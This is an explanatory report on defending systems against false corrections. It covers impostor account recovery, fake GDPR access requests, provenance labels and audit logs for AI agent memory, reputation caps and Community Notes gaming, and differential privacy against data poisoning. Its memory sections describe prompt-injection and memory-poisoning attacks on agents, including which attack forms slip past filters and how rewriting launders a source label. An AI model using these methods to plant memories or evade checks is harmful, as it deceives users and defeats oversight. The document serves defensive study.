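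The complaint also says Clorox had a procedure for employees who could not use its self-service reset tool. Staff were supposed to ask for details such as the name of the employee's manager, then email both the employee and the manager about the reset. A manager's name is weak proof of identity, since it may be on LinkedIn. The email would have been more useful because it could have warned the real employee early in the attack.

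### False requests for personal data

An impostor may not need to log in if the company will send him the account's contents. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to see the data that organisations hold about them. They can also ask organisations to correct or delete it.

Pavur and Knerr (2019), in *GDPArrrrr*, tested whether an impostor could abuse the right of access. James Pavur, then a doctoral student at Oxford, sent requests to about 150 organisations in the name of Casey Knerr, a security consultant. She consented to the experiment and could withdraw, but took no direct part in the correspondence. Pavur wrote from a new email account in her name and began with only basic public information about her. He sent the requests in two waves of 75, and could use what he learned from the first wave in the second.

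The researchers did not forge identity documents or make false sworn statements. In a few cases, an organisation asked for weak evidence, such as a postmarked envelope, and they supplied genuine evidence to see what a forger could have obtained.

About a quarter of the organisations never responded. Roughly two-thirds of those that replied revealed whether Knerr had used their services. Some of these were dating sites, where even the existence of an account can be private.

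Slightly more than half of the organisations held data about her. Pavur and Knerr report what happened in this group:

| Outcome | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Sent sensitive data without verifying who had asked | 25% |
| Asked for proof that the researchers thought easy to steal or forge | 15% |
| Wrongly said they held no data about her | 5% |
| Misread the request and deleted her account without further checks | 3% |

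A quarter of this group is about 20 organisations, but Inside Privacy's *New research exposes perils of bogus access requests under GDPR* reported the figure as 24% of all the companies surveyed, which would be about 36. The data ranged from public records to Knerr's US Social Security number and account passwords.

A request to see data should not change the data, but a few organisations in this experiment misunderstood an impostor's letter and deleted a genuine customer's account. These deletions are the experiment's clearest example of a correction channel.

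The study involved only one victim, whom the attacker knew. Pavur and Knerr did not choose the organisations at random, and most of them did business in Britain or the United States. The rates are therefore a poor guide to organisations in general, but a criminal willing to forge documents would probably have done better than Pavur and Knerr did.

Pavur and Knerr argue that GDPR gave organisations reasons to be careless. Organisations normally had a month to answer a request for personal data, had to explain any refusal, and risked fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever was greater, for breaking the rules. Under GDPR, they can use "all reasonable measures" to verify a requester's identity, but should not keep personal data only for that purpose. Sending the data could therefore look safer than risking the refusal of a genuine request.

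### Later studies of access requests

Other researchers also found weak checks. *GDPR* (2020) studied how organisations around the world handled requests and found flaws in more than 32% of the organisations it targeted. *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) describes an earlier study that sent requests to 334 organisations, 58 of which (about 17%) supplied data without verifying the sender.

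These percentages do not show whether practice improved after 2019, because the studies approached different organisations and a "flaw" in a procedure covers more than sending data to an impostor. Di Martino, Meers and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR ‘Right Of Access’ Policies*, also compared earlier studies and found that those studies had demonstrated policies weak enough to risk data breaches. They returned to organisations that researchers had already told about the problems, which measures improvement better than comparing separate samples.

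### NIST's rules for account recovery

In 2025 NIST published new rules for account recovery in its guideline SP 800-63B-4. It wrote them for US government online services, so they do not bind Meta or Clorox, but they are a useful standard for comparison. They recognise four main ways to recover an account:

- **A saved code**, which the owner stored before losing access.
- **An issued code**, which the service sends to a postal address, email address or phone number that it has already validated for the account.
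- **A recovery contact**, someone the owner chose in advance, who receives a code and passes it on.
- **Repeated identity proofing**, in which the owner proves her identity again, for example with an official document. This only works if the service checked her identity before, since it otherwise has nothing to compare the new evidence with.

One code is enough to recover an account protected only by a password. Accounts with stronger protection need more, such as two codes obtained in different ways, or one code and a login factor that the owner still has. The service must also notify the owner of every recovery, so that she can object if it wasn't her.

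Each of the three cases lacked a check that ties the requester to something the service already knew about the owner:

| Case | What the requester supplied | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | An email address that was not on the account | Comparing it with the validated address |
| Clorox, according to its complaint | A claim to be an employee | Any valid proof of identity before resetting the password and MFA |
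| Access requests, at about a quarter of organisations holding data | Knerr's name and an unfamiliar email address | A login, or a code sent to an address already on file |

NIST's rule on issued codes would have stopped the Instagram attack as Meta describes it, because the reset link would have gone to the owner. At Clorox, the caller would have had to provide a code or prove their identity again. The name of the employee's manager would not have been enough, because NIST does not count knowing facts about a person as a recovery method.

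The rules do not cover requests for personal data, and they would be harder to apply there. A shop could ask Knerr to log in, or write to the address it already had for her. A data broker collects information about people who are not its customers, so it may have no account for her and no address it knows to be hers. It could ask for a passport, but it would then collect another sensitive document from everyone who wanted to know what it held.

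### The cost to people who are locked out

Stricter recovery checks also lock out genuine owners. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company gets 100,000 recovery requests a month and 1% come from impostors. A new check stops 95% of the impostors but also turns away 10% of the owners. Each month, the check prevents 950 takeovers and locks out 9,900 owners, more than ten for every takeover it prevents.

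The check missing at Instagram would have inconvenienced most users less than that, because anyone who could still open the registered mailbox would have passed it. Owners who had lost access to their mailbox would have needed another route. The check could even help a thief who had already taken over an account and replaced the address on file with his own, because the company would send him the reset link and reject the owner's real address as unfamiliar. A waiting period during which the owner could still cancel the change from the previous address would help, but it would also delay legitimate changes.

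Many Meta users were already struggling to recover stolen accounts. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General Moody Leads AGs Calling on Meta to Protect Users’ Accounts* reports that 40 state attorneys general demanded that Meta address a rise in takeovers. A *Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Meta did nothing for users locked out by hackers, because it had cut most of its customer support staff. It cites a March 2024 letter from state attorneys general as evidence that complaints about takeovers had risen by 270% to 740% in a year. These are allegations, and more complaints do not necessarily mean that recovery had become harder, but they help explain why Meta wanted a faster system.

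Meta says automated support increased the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in 2025, according to Isaac and Tan. The figure does not show how many would have recovered their accounts anyway, or how often the system helped an impostor. But if the figure is roughly right, turning off automated support altogether would leave many owners worse off.

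Some victims of the 2026 attacks recovered their accounts much faster than others. The security researcher Jane Wong, a former Meta employee, told Reuters that she got her account back in five to ten minutes. Other victims told 404 Media that they could not reach a human. The Decoder cites an estimate that Meta's manual review takes days. A thief may sell the username before the review is finished.

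NIST's saved codes would let owners back into their accounts without their old email account or a support agent. But owners would have to store a code somewhere safe beforehand, and people who lose both their password and access to their email may well have lost the code too.

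## Provenance checks: recording where a memory or correction came from

A provenance check uses the recorded source of each piece of information in an assistant's memory to limit what the assistant can do with it. It is similar to the email check missing at Instagram, which would have tied each reset request to something Meta already knew about the account's owner. Microsoft has built parts of this into Copilot, and researchers tested several more complete designs in 2026. These designs can stop many planted memories from causing harm, but they cannot verify whether a statement is true.

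### What Microsoft checks and logs

In June 2026 Microsoft described how it protects the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. The description draws on weaknesses that researchers Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror had reported to the company.

Before Copilot stores a memory, classifiers look for prompt injection in the content and remove what they find. Another check, Task Adherence, compares the attempt to store a memory with what the user wanted. If the user only asked for a summary of a document, the check should flag an attempt to save a new rule about their email. Microsoft says Copilot is "designed to run" this check on every explicit memory write, but does not mention it for memories that Copilot forms in other ways.

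When a memory changes, Copilot adds an entry to the audit log of the user's organisation. The organisation's security staff can search these entries with Microsoft's Defender and Sentinel tools, combine them with other records and set up alerts. The organisation can also find and remove AI-related data with the tools it already uses for legal and compliance searches.

The log records when a memory changed, but tracing the memory back to its source is still a goal. Microsoft writes that "the goal is end-to-end traceability", from the content Copilot read, to what it remembered, to how the memory affected later conversations. Two of the company's five design principles are that a memory should carry clear information about its origin before Copilot stores it, and that ordinary software should control access to memory, because instructions to a model are not a reliable barrier. Microsoft presents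 all five principles as the direction it is heading in, not as finished features.

All of this is the company's own account. It includes no figures for how many planted memories the checks stop or how many genuine ones they block, so outsiders can't compare Copilot with the systems that researchers have tested.

### How source labels work

When an agent summarises a web page into its memory, the summary may read as though the user had said it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call this laundering, because the information survives while its doubtful origin disappears. They propose labels that stay with the information:

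1. **Label each input.** Software assigns a label according to the channel the input came through. From least to most trusted, the labels are unknown, external (such as a web page or email), trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The model cannot change them, so a web page gains nothing by claiming that the user has confirmed its contents.
2. **Pass the label on.** When the agent combines several inputs into a note, each claim in the note gets the lowest label among the sources that support it. If a trusted tool fetches a web page, its output still counts as external.
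3. **Check before storage.** Software confirms that the note has a label, and treats a missing one as unknown. Xu and colleagues then store external information with its label attached. A stricter system can hold it back. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory, lets developers keep an entry out of all searches until a person approves it.
4. **Check again before an action.** A program compares the label with the risk. An external label is enough for looking something up, while navigating to a page requires user history. Sending a message, buying something or changing a password requires information that the user has confirmed.

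Suppose the baker tells her assistant that she pays Hill Farm for flour on the first of each month. She then asks it to find the farm's details, and it reads a web page that gives a bank account number. The assistant stores a single sentence saying that she pays into that Hill Farm account on the first of each month. Without source labels, the whole sentence would later look like something she had said.

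With labels, the program treats the date as user history and the account number as external. When the baker asks the assistant to pay the flour bill, the program finds that the number came from a web page and stops the payment until she confirms that account. The pause gives her a chance to compare the number with the one on an old invoice, in case a fraudster wrote the page. Confirming the farm's delivery address earlier would not have made the account number more trusted.

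Some systems give each note only one label. Such a system would label the baker's whole note external, so the assistant would have to treat the payment date as a stranger's claim, even though she supplied it herself.

The software must also identify which source supplied each part of a note. Xu and colleagues match details such as account numbers and web addresses, and attribute a detail to the least trusted source when several could have supplied it. Matching exact text is not enough in general, because a source can still influence a note after the agent rewords the text, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out.

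*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) scores how strongly each earlier memory entry influenced a new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an untrusted entry scores above a chosen threshold, the new entry inherits its untrusted label. The simplest method gives a score of 1 to every entry the agent had just retrieved, which misses little but marks many harmless entries as untrusted. Other methods use a second model to judge the influence, or measure it inside the agent's own model, which requires access to the weights.

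Estimated links can weaken as an agent rewrites its own notes. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the first link had a strength of 0.9 and each later one was 0.7 times as strong as the one before, so the fourth was 0.31 and the fifth 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, a note would keep its untrusted label through four rewrites and lose it at the fifth. By default, their system then treats the note as trusted, so a stranger's claim could become trusted through repeated rewriting alone. Developers can reverse the default, but more harmless notes would then count as untrusted.

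### How well the defences of 2026 worked

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres and colleagues tested a defence called AM-Sentry on five memory agents, each running on four models. The attacks came in emails and calendar invitations. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the planted memories and acted on them about 60% of the time. With the strictest version of AM-Sentry, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on three of the models, and 20% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B.

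In AM-Sentry, one language model scores each candidate memory on a checklist before storage, and a second looks for signs that an attacker has misled the first. A final screen examines memories when the agent retrieves them. Llama filled in the checklist poorly and let 77% of the planted memories into storage, so its result depended heavily on the final screen.

The source is only one item on that checklist. A user's own statement scores 1.0 for source trust, an internal contact 0.8, a client 0.3 and an untrusted outsider 0. Memories that seem able to change the agent's behaviour fail outright, and the others need an overall score of at least 0.4:

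```
score = 0.6 × (sensitivity + source trust) / 2
      + 0.4 × (average of four other items)
```

An outsider's message that scored 1 on everything except its source would get 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 and pass. AM-Sentry's results therefore don't show how well provenance works by itself, because they come from a mixture of checks.

The loss of usefulness was small. Torres and colleagues asked the agents about a simulated working week and scored their answers against reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For the agent they report in most detail, the stricter settings typically lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.04. Llama lost more useful memories because it blocked genuine ones indiscriminately. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, and one who did might get round the checklist.

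Filters for prompt injection have a larger gap. Dash and colleagues tested four on MPBench's attacks, and all four caught far fewer attacks that looked like ordinary information than attacks with obvious signs such as commands. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the obvious attacks and 43% of the others. PIGuard raised few false alarms but missed most attacks, while DataFilter and CommandSans flagged about half of the harmless texts. Dash and colleagues retrained or adapted three of the filters for memory attacks, but none then caught more than 62% overall. Microsoft also uses classifiers for prompt injection, but nobody appears to have published a test of them on memory attacks.

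A filter can't detect a plain falsehood without correct information to check it against. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 false statements to an agent's memory, such as that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when he had 20. These statements made up 1.2% of the memory, and accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. The memory system's filter had caught 83% of prompt injections in another test, but it stopped none of the 360 false statements.

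The same system also ranked memories partly by their source:

```
score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust + other terms
```

Trust was 0 for untrusted sources and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. With the original settings, a = 0.60 and b = 0.15, the user's conversations had an advantage of 0.15 × 0.7, or 0.105. A false memory could overcome this if its similarity to the question was higher by 0.105/0.60, or 0.175. The planted statements' similarity was 0.32 higher because Karunanidhi had worded them like the questions, so the ranking made almost no difference.

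Changing the settings to a = 0.45 and b = 0.35 raised the required advantage to 0.54. This produced some improvement under attack, but made genuine information from untrusted sources almost impossible to find:

| Contents of the memory | Accuracy without source ranking | Accuracy with the stronger ranking |
|---|---|---|
| False statements, with all other material trusted | 30% | 48% |
| False statements, with about a fifth of the other material untrusted | 32% | 70% |
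| No false statements, but the correct answers came from untrusted sources | 86% | 4% |

The 70% figure overstates how well the ranking works, because the ranking also removed irrelevant material that might have confused the model. The last row shows what could happen to someone whose assistant learns mostly from emails and web pages. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of retrieved memories from untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores, but has not tested this.

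Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent read external memories freely and checking the source only when an action carries some risk. In a test with 30 invented attacks, the attack success rate fell from 93% to zero, and all 12 actions that users had confirmed still went ahead. The zero is largely a result of the test's design, because the program refuses every high-risk action without a recorded confirmation and the attacks by definition lacked one.

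Their comparisons with simpler versions are more informative. One version wrote the source into the text of each memory but had no program to enforce it. Attacks still succeeded 97% of the time with memories written by one model and 100% with those written by another, so a label does little to stop attacks if the model can ignore it. Another version had the program but no reliable labels. It stopped the attacks, but it also blocked every action that users had confirmed.

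Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with digital signatures, which prove who wrote an entry. In a scripted test, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack, while signatures stopped only one. Signatures failed when the agent had written the harmful note itself from a stranger's text, because the agent's signature was genuine. In a set of banking tasks, MemLineage also stopped six attacks that had all succeeded without it, but the researchers had deliberately made the model easy to fool. In the normal set-up, only one of the six attacks worked without a defence.

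Most of an assistant's work involves no attack. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy. Together, the defences used 4.5% more tokens, the units of text a model processes. But one defence, which judged memories as the agent retrieved them, withheld at least one memory on 15% of questions. An auditor examined 50 of the withheld memories and found reason to suspect only two. A company that measured only accuracy would not have noticed this problem. The experiment does not show how much provenance checks would disrupt ordinary use, because it treated every message as coming from the user and the check never blocked anything.

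### What a source label leaves out

A label records the channel information came through, not whether the information is true. The farm's real website might give an old account number, and the baker might mistype a new one. Someone with a genuine login can also lie. In Dong and colleagues' attack on a shared hospital agent, the misleading records came from an ordinary user, so a label reading "user" would have made them look reliable. The label would have to name the individual, and the agent would need a rule about which users to trust on which patients.

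Labels can also be wrong when text arrives through a misleading channel. If software labelled everything in the message box as the user's words, text placed there by the promotional buttons that Microsoft found would give an advertiser the user's authority. The software could avoid this by recording that the text came from a link.

Attackers may also try to improve a label. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that a system should permanently record the origin of information when it first stores it. If the system works out the origin later, from a note's wording or its recorded links, an attacker may already have got the agent to turn a web page into a trustworthy-looking summary. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a planted statement could earn a high trust score through confident wording. Its remedy is to use the lower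 of the wording score and the source score.

Errors in the labels can block legitimate actions or let attacks through, depending on the type of error. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the source information, no attack succeeded, but only 81% of legitimate actions went ahead. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they labelled 10% of the actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% did.

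### When users approve by habit

Xu and colleagues' system relies on users to confirm risky actions, but the researchers did not study how people respond when they see such requests every day. A user who has approved a hundred harmless requests may approve the next without reading it.

Some attacks in MPBench exploit routine approval. The planted text takes effect only when the user gives an ordinary "yes" during the task, without having agreed to the memory. Dash and colleagues found that OpenClaw stored the planted text in 68% of these attacks, compared with 18% of attacks that directly told it to remember something. For Hermes, the figures were 76% and 43%.

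A confirmation is more useful if it names the detail and its source. The baker would learn little from a button marked "Continue", but might stop if the assistant told her that the account number came from a web page rather than one of the farm's invoices. Such requests should also be rare. Xu and colleagues keep the number down by asking for confirmation of risky actions, not of every memory.

Asking about the memories themselves is harder. Microsoft notes that an assistant usually updates its memory at a different time from the user's interactions, so there may be no natural moment for a question. *memorywire* offers an optional feature that learns from a reviewer's decisions and, after enough consistent ones, approves similar entries automatically. This saves work, but an attacker could exploit it by making a harmful entry resemble the ones the reviewer always approves.

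### Finding and removing what came from a bad source

Suppose the baker discovers that the web page was fraudulent. By then, the assistant may have copied the account number from its original note into a list of suppliers, and from there into a saved procedure for paying bills. If every entry records its sources, software can follow the links from the page to all three entries. It can then remove the account number and keep the payment date, which came from the baker.

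*memorywire* reports a test of seven ways to clean a memory containing 30 planted entries. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and were higher when a method removed the planted entries, kept the genuine ones and prevented the planted ones from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, with 0.64, while a program that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. No automatic method could remove a planted instruction from an otherwise genuine memory from a trusted source without destroying the genuine part too. *memorywire*'s recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. The format's developer also created the test, so the result needs independent confirmation.

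Asking an agent to clean up its own memory is much less predictable. Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system. OpenClaw removed the planted memory without losing any required genuine ones in 93% of cases, while Hermes did so in 24%.

Removing false entries may not correct the work that the agent based on them. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent with three linked false memories about the label on a button. Several repair methods deleted the false memories, but the agent still gave a wrong answer. It recovered only when the system also repeated the affected steps. The most complete repair then stored new memories based on the corrected result. This was a single example, but the baker's assistant would likewise need to redo next month's payments if it had already drafted them. Repairing its memory would not get back money already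 sent to the fraudster.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) stresses that an operator can repair only the copies it finds. Lin and colleagues warn that deleting the visible entry can leave retrievable traces in compressed memories. A search for the account number might miss a summary that mentions the farm's "updated payment details", but the operator could still find the summary if the system had recorded its link to the original note.

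Tracing becomes much harder once a company has trained a model on the bad entry. A good record can show which training runs used the entry, but the company must retrain without it or return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If the company trained only an adapter (a small set of added weights), it can remove the adapter but loses everything else the adapter learned. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, the operator must then check for adapters derived from the bad one, saved intermediate results and other agents that relied on the model.

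### The log is personal data too

Tracing the baker's note requires a log of which page her assistant read, when it read it and what she approved. If the page had been about a disease, that log entry could reveal more about her than anything in the assistant's memory. *memorywire* also logs every search of the memory, which helps a company detect someone extracting private notes but creates a detailed record of what the user has been doing. An impostor who obtained such a log through a false access request, like those in Pavur and Knerr's experiment, would get part of the baker's reading history as well as her notes.

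At work, a user's employer may be able to read the log. Copilot's log already shows security staff when an employee's Copilot memory changes. If Microsoft achieves the traceability it wants, the log would also link the documents the employee opened to what Copilot stored from them.

Provenance logs can also outlast the memories they describe. When someone deletes a memory in MemLineage, the system keeps the original log entry and adds a marker recording why. This prevents an attacker from quietly erasing evidence. The original log entry is a code calculated from the memory's ID and signature, so it shows that the memory existed without revealing the text.

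A user who asks a company to erase her data may want the provenance log erased too, but the company could then no longer trace what came from a bad source. Storing only the type of source and an ID, and deleting both after a fixed period, would expose less about her. The period would have to be long enough to trace planted memories that cause no trouble for months.

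## Rate-limited trust: capping what one contributor can change

A provenance record can show which account supplied a correction, but the company still has to decide how far to believe that account. Under rate-limited trust, the company caps how much and how fast a contributor can change the system until they have a record of reliability. The cap works even when nobody recognises a lie, which is useful because filters are poor at recognising them. But it restricts honest newcomers as much as dishonest ones.

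### The Influence Limiter

The main proposal comes from research on recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what someone will like. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarise an algorithm they had published a year earlier, the Influence Limiter. It gives each rater a reputation, R, and lets the rater move a prediction only in proportion to it. With squared error as the measure of accuracy, the rule is:

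```
share          = R, or 1 if R is above 1
new prediction = old prediction + share × (report − old prediction)

once the outcome is known:
R changes by share × (error of old prediction − error of report)

error of a prediction = (outcome − prediction)²
```

The report is the prediction the system would make if it trusted the rater completely. R rises if the report was closer to the outcome than the old prediction, and falls if it was further away. Every new account starts with R = c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will tolerate from them.

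Suppose a map service estimates a 0.5 probability that a bakery closes at five on Saturdays, and the same for a florist. It wants to limit the total damage from ten fake accounts to 1 unit, so it starts each new account at 0.1. A customer who found the bakery locked at half past five correctly reports that it closes at five. She then wrongly reports the same closing time for the florist.

| | Bakery (true report) | Florist (false report) |
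|---|---|---|
| R before | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| Estimate before her report | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Estimate after her report | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 |
| Change in R | +0.025 | −0.094 |
| R after | 0.125 | 0.031 |

She lost more credit for the false report than she had gained for the true one, and the loss would be the same whether she lied or misread a sign. The rule is also cautious. The squared error for the bakery fell by 0.048, but she gained only 0.025 in credit. For the florist, the error rose by 0.066, and she lost 0.094.

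R therefore never overstates the net good an account has done. It also can't fall below zero, because an account can lose at most its share on each report. So an account's net damage never exceeds the 0.1 it started with, and ten fake accounts can do at most 1 unit in total, the same damage as turning one perfectly correct prediction into a completely wrong one. A hundred accounts could do 10 units, so the operator has to guess in advance how many accounts an attacker will have.

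Unlike Dawid-Skene, the Influence Limiter gives very little credit for agreeing with the existing estimate. A correct report adds 25% to R when the estimate was 0.5, but only 1% when it was already 0.9.

### What honest contributors lose

If every report settles an evenly balanced question, as the one about the bakery did, an honest rater needs 11 correct reports to go from 0.1 to full influence. To withstand 1,000 fake accounts instead of ten, the service would start new accounts at 0.001, and an honest rater would then need 31. Withstanding 100 times as many fake accounts therefore requires about three times as many correct reports from each honest rater.

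Resnick and Sami proved a general version of this. The total information that the system discards from an honest rater across all her ratings grows no faster than the logarithm of n/c. They also proved that any algorithm with the same guarantee must discard about that much in the worst case. A system can't distinguish an informed rater from someone guessing at random until it has seen many ratings from both, so it has to limit the influence of both.

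If an attacker can create any number of accounts, capping what each one can change does not limit the total damage. A system of this kind could limit the damage only by ignoring everyone, which would make it useless.

### Corrections that have no outcome

The Influence Limiter needs an outcome to score each report against. In a recommender system, this is the later rating by the person who received the recommendation. Some corrections to AI systems can be checked in a similar way. A shop's owner or another customer can confirm its hours, and a programmer can run code that a user has marked as broken.

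A thumbs-up usually has no outcome to check it against, so the company may never learn whether the answer was true. For an invented animal like the one in the MIT experiment, there is nothing to look up. Staff could check a sample of ratings, but this would be expensive for a service with millions of users. Often only the user can judge whether a note in an assistant's memory is right. An account recovery does have an outcome, since the real owner will eventually complain, but a cap doesn't help there because a company can't grant only part of a password reset.

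A company could use other raters' verdict as the outcome, but then an attacker's accounts can confirm one another and gain reputation together. The guarantee also covers only the immediate change to a prediction. Resnick and Sami left the effect on later predictions for future work. Later effects would matter for an agent, which may copy a false memory into new ones.

### Earning the right to contribute

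The English Wikipedia uses a simpler cap. An account must usually be at least four days old and have made ten edits before it can create an article directly or change a semi-protected one. For some of the most disputed subjects, the threshold is 30 days and 500 edits. Most articles have no such protection.

These thresholds count edits regardless of quality, so correcting ten commas is enough to pass the lower one. They mainly stop people who act on impulse, since an attacker who wanted to plant a sentence just before a scheduled copy of the encyclopedia could open an account the week before.

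Community Notes, the system that lets users of X attach corrections to misleading posts, requires more of its contributors. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that they need six months on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. They start by rating other people's notes and can write their own only after their rating score reaches 5. The score rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status, and falls when it doesn't. When Twitter (now X) announced this rule in 2022, it added that writers whose notes repeatedly turned out to be unhelpful could temporarily lose the ability to write more.

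The score resembles the Influence Limiter's reputation, but its outcome is the verdict of the other contributors. X therefore also requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Its program models each rating as:

```
predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

μ    the average across all ratings
i_u  how generous the rater is
i_n  how helpful the note is in general
f_u  the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints
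f_n  the note's position on the same scale
```

The program works out the positions from past ratings, and the scale usually corresponds to political orientation. X shows a note only if i_n passes a threshold, typically 0.40. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) point out in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that the program penalises large values of i five times as heavily as large values of f. It therefore attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible.

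Leaving out the penalties and the two averages, μ and i_u, estimating i_n is like drawing a straight line through a chart of ratings against raters' positions and reading the line's height in the middle. Suppose everyone at −1 rates a note 1 and everyone at +1 rates it 0, so the height in the middle is 0.5. A thousand more supporters at −1 would win a simple majority vote, but here they would leave the height at 0.5, because only support from the other side can raise it.

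### Can one person fake agreement?

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, tested whether one person could run accounts that appeared to hold opposing views and then have them agree. They simulated this using X's published ratings from January 2025. Among recent notes that had at least ten ratings and scored below the median, fewer than ten added ratings could have pushed 7.0% over the threshold, or 10.7% if the fake accounts could take more extreme positions than they reached in the simulation. None of the notes that raters had clearly judged unhelpful could be moved with so few ratings.

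The researchers estimate the cost at about $30 a note, almost all of it for one month of phone service to keep ten accounts eligible. Because X also requires accounts to be six months old, an attacker would have to plan ahead or buy old ones.

The estimates leave out X's other safeguards. X looks for accounts that rate notes similarly, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. The fake accounts would meet the last requirement automatically, but an attacker who used them on many notes would be easier to detect. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know these safeguards well but have an interest in presenting them favourably.

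After the study, X added a safeguard that stops attackers from choosing their target. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. According to Selvam and colleagues, if X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts for enough of them to be asked. An AI company could similarly ask randomly chosen users to rate particular answers, which would take away the choice of subject and answers that the MIT attacker depended on.

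Attackers can also try to suppress true notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters, some of whom deliberately marked down helpful notes. A filter removed most of these raters while they were few. When they made up about 12% of all raters, they shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer flagged them as unusual, and only unhelpful notes appeared.

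A breakdown on that scale seems unlikely on X itself, because 12% of the 583,285 raters in Chuai and colleagues' dataset would be about 70,000 people. Suppressing particular notes is more realistic. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a group making up 5% to 20% of raters could do this. The results depend on assumptions about how people rate, and the simulated algorithm withheld more than 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest.

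People have tried this on the real service. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its over 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note correcting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note lost its helpful status about a day later. The journal's researchers found at least twenty more appeals by that channel and one other.

The appeal may not be why the note disappeared. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappear, that displaying a note attracts many new ratings, and that people whose views differ from the writer's tend to vote against it. If the channel's subscribers did vote, they were real people with one account each, so a limit on accounts would not have stopped them.

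### The delay

A false post can spread while a note waits for agreement. Truong and colleagues cite research showing that only 8.3% of notes written up to January 2025 reached helpful status, after an average of 26 hours. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a shorter estimate of 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. The estimates come from different samples, but by either one, most readers see the post without the note.

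The delay tends to be worst where a correction matters most. Researchers cited by Mohammadi and colleagues found that accurate notes are less likely to appear on polarising subjects. One report found that X never showed users 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election.

Low publication rates may also drive contributors away. The share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024, according to research cited by Truong and colleagues. With fewer contributors, agreement would take longer, and an attacker's fixed number of accounts would make up a larger share of the raters.

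### Differential privacy as a cap on training

Reputation and agreement affect which contributions a company accepts. Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one of them during training. It is a property of the training method, and Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, define it as follows:

```
P( M(D) is in S ) ≤ e^ε × P( M(D′) is in S ) + δ
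```

M is the training method, which must include some randomness. D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one item, and S is any set of possible models, such as all those that give a particular false answer. A smaller ε means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for exceptions, which is zero in the strictest version. Developers usually meet the definition by limiting how much each example can change the weights and adding random noise to those changes.

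The same limit reduces both leakage and poisoning. If training produces nearly the same range of models with or without one person's rated conversation, the model can reveal little about that conversation, and a test of whether it was in the training data has little to detect. For the same reason, one false rating can't change the model much.

An attacker who changes k items can use up the allowance k times, so the factor becomes e^(kε). Suppose that clean training has a 1% chance of producing a model that gives a certain false answer. With δ at zero, the attacker can raise that chance at most to:

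| Items the attacker changes (k) | Highest possible chance, ε = 0.1 | Highest possible chance, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.7% | No limit |
| 30 | 20% | No limit |
| 50 | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means the formula gives more than 100%, so it provides no guarantee. Privacy weakens in the same way. If a family mentions the same illness in 30 conversations, that fact is much less protected than one mentioned once.

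The protection depends on whether an item is a rating or an account. If each rating is an item, the 200 poisoned ratings in the MIT experiment would far exceed what either value of ε in the table can contain. Treating each account as an item makes one user's 200 ratings count as a single change, but the company must then limit the combined effect of everything an account submits. An attacker with 50 accounts would still escape the limit at ε = 0.1.

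Ma and colleagues also calculated how many items an attacker needs to change. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, halving the trained model's average distance from the attacker's goal takes at least 7 changed items, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24. In their tests on an artificial dataset of 317 items, changing 10 achieved little, but attacks grew more effective as the number rose from 20 to 100. On a set of 1,598 wines, with weaker protection (ε of 1), changing 100 moved the model substantially towards rating a poor wine as good.

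The attacks did less damage than the formula permits. Either the protection is better in practice than the guarantee, or the researchers missed a stronger attack. They tested simple statistical models and assumed an attacker who knew the whole training set, so the numbers don't apply to a chatbot.

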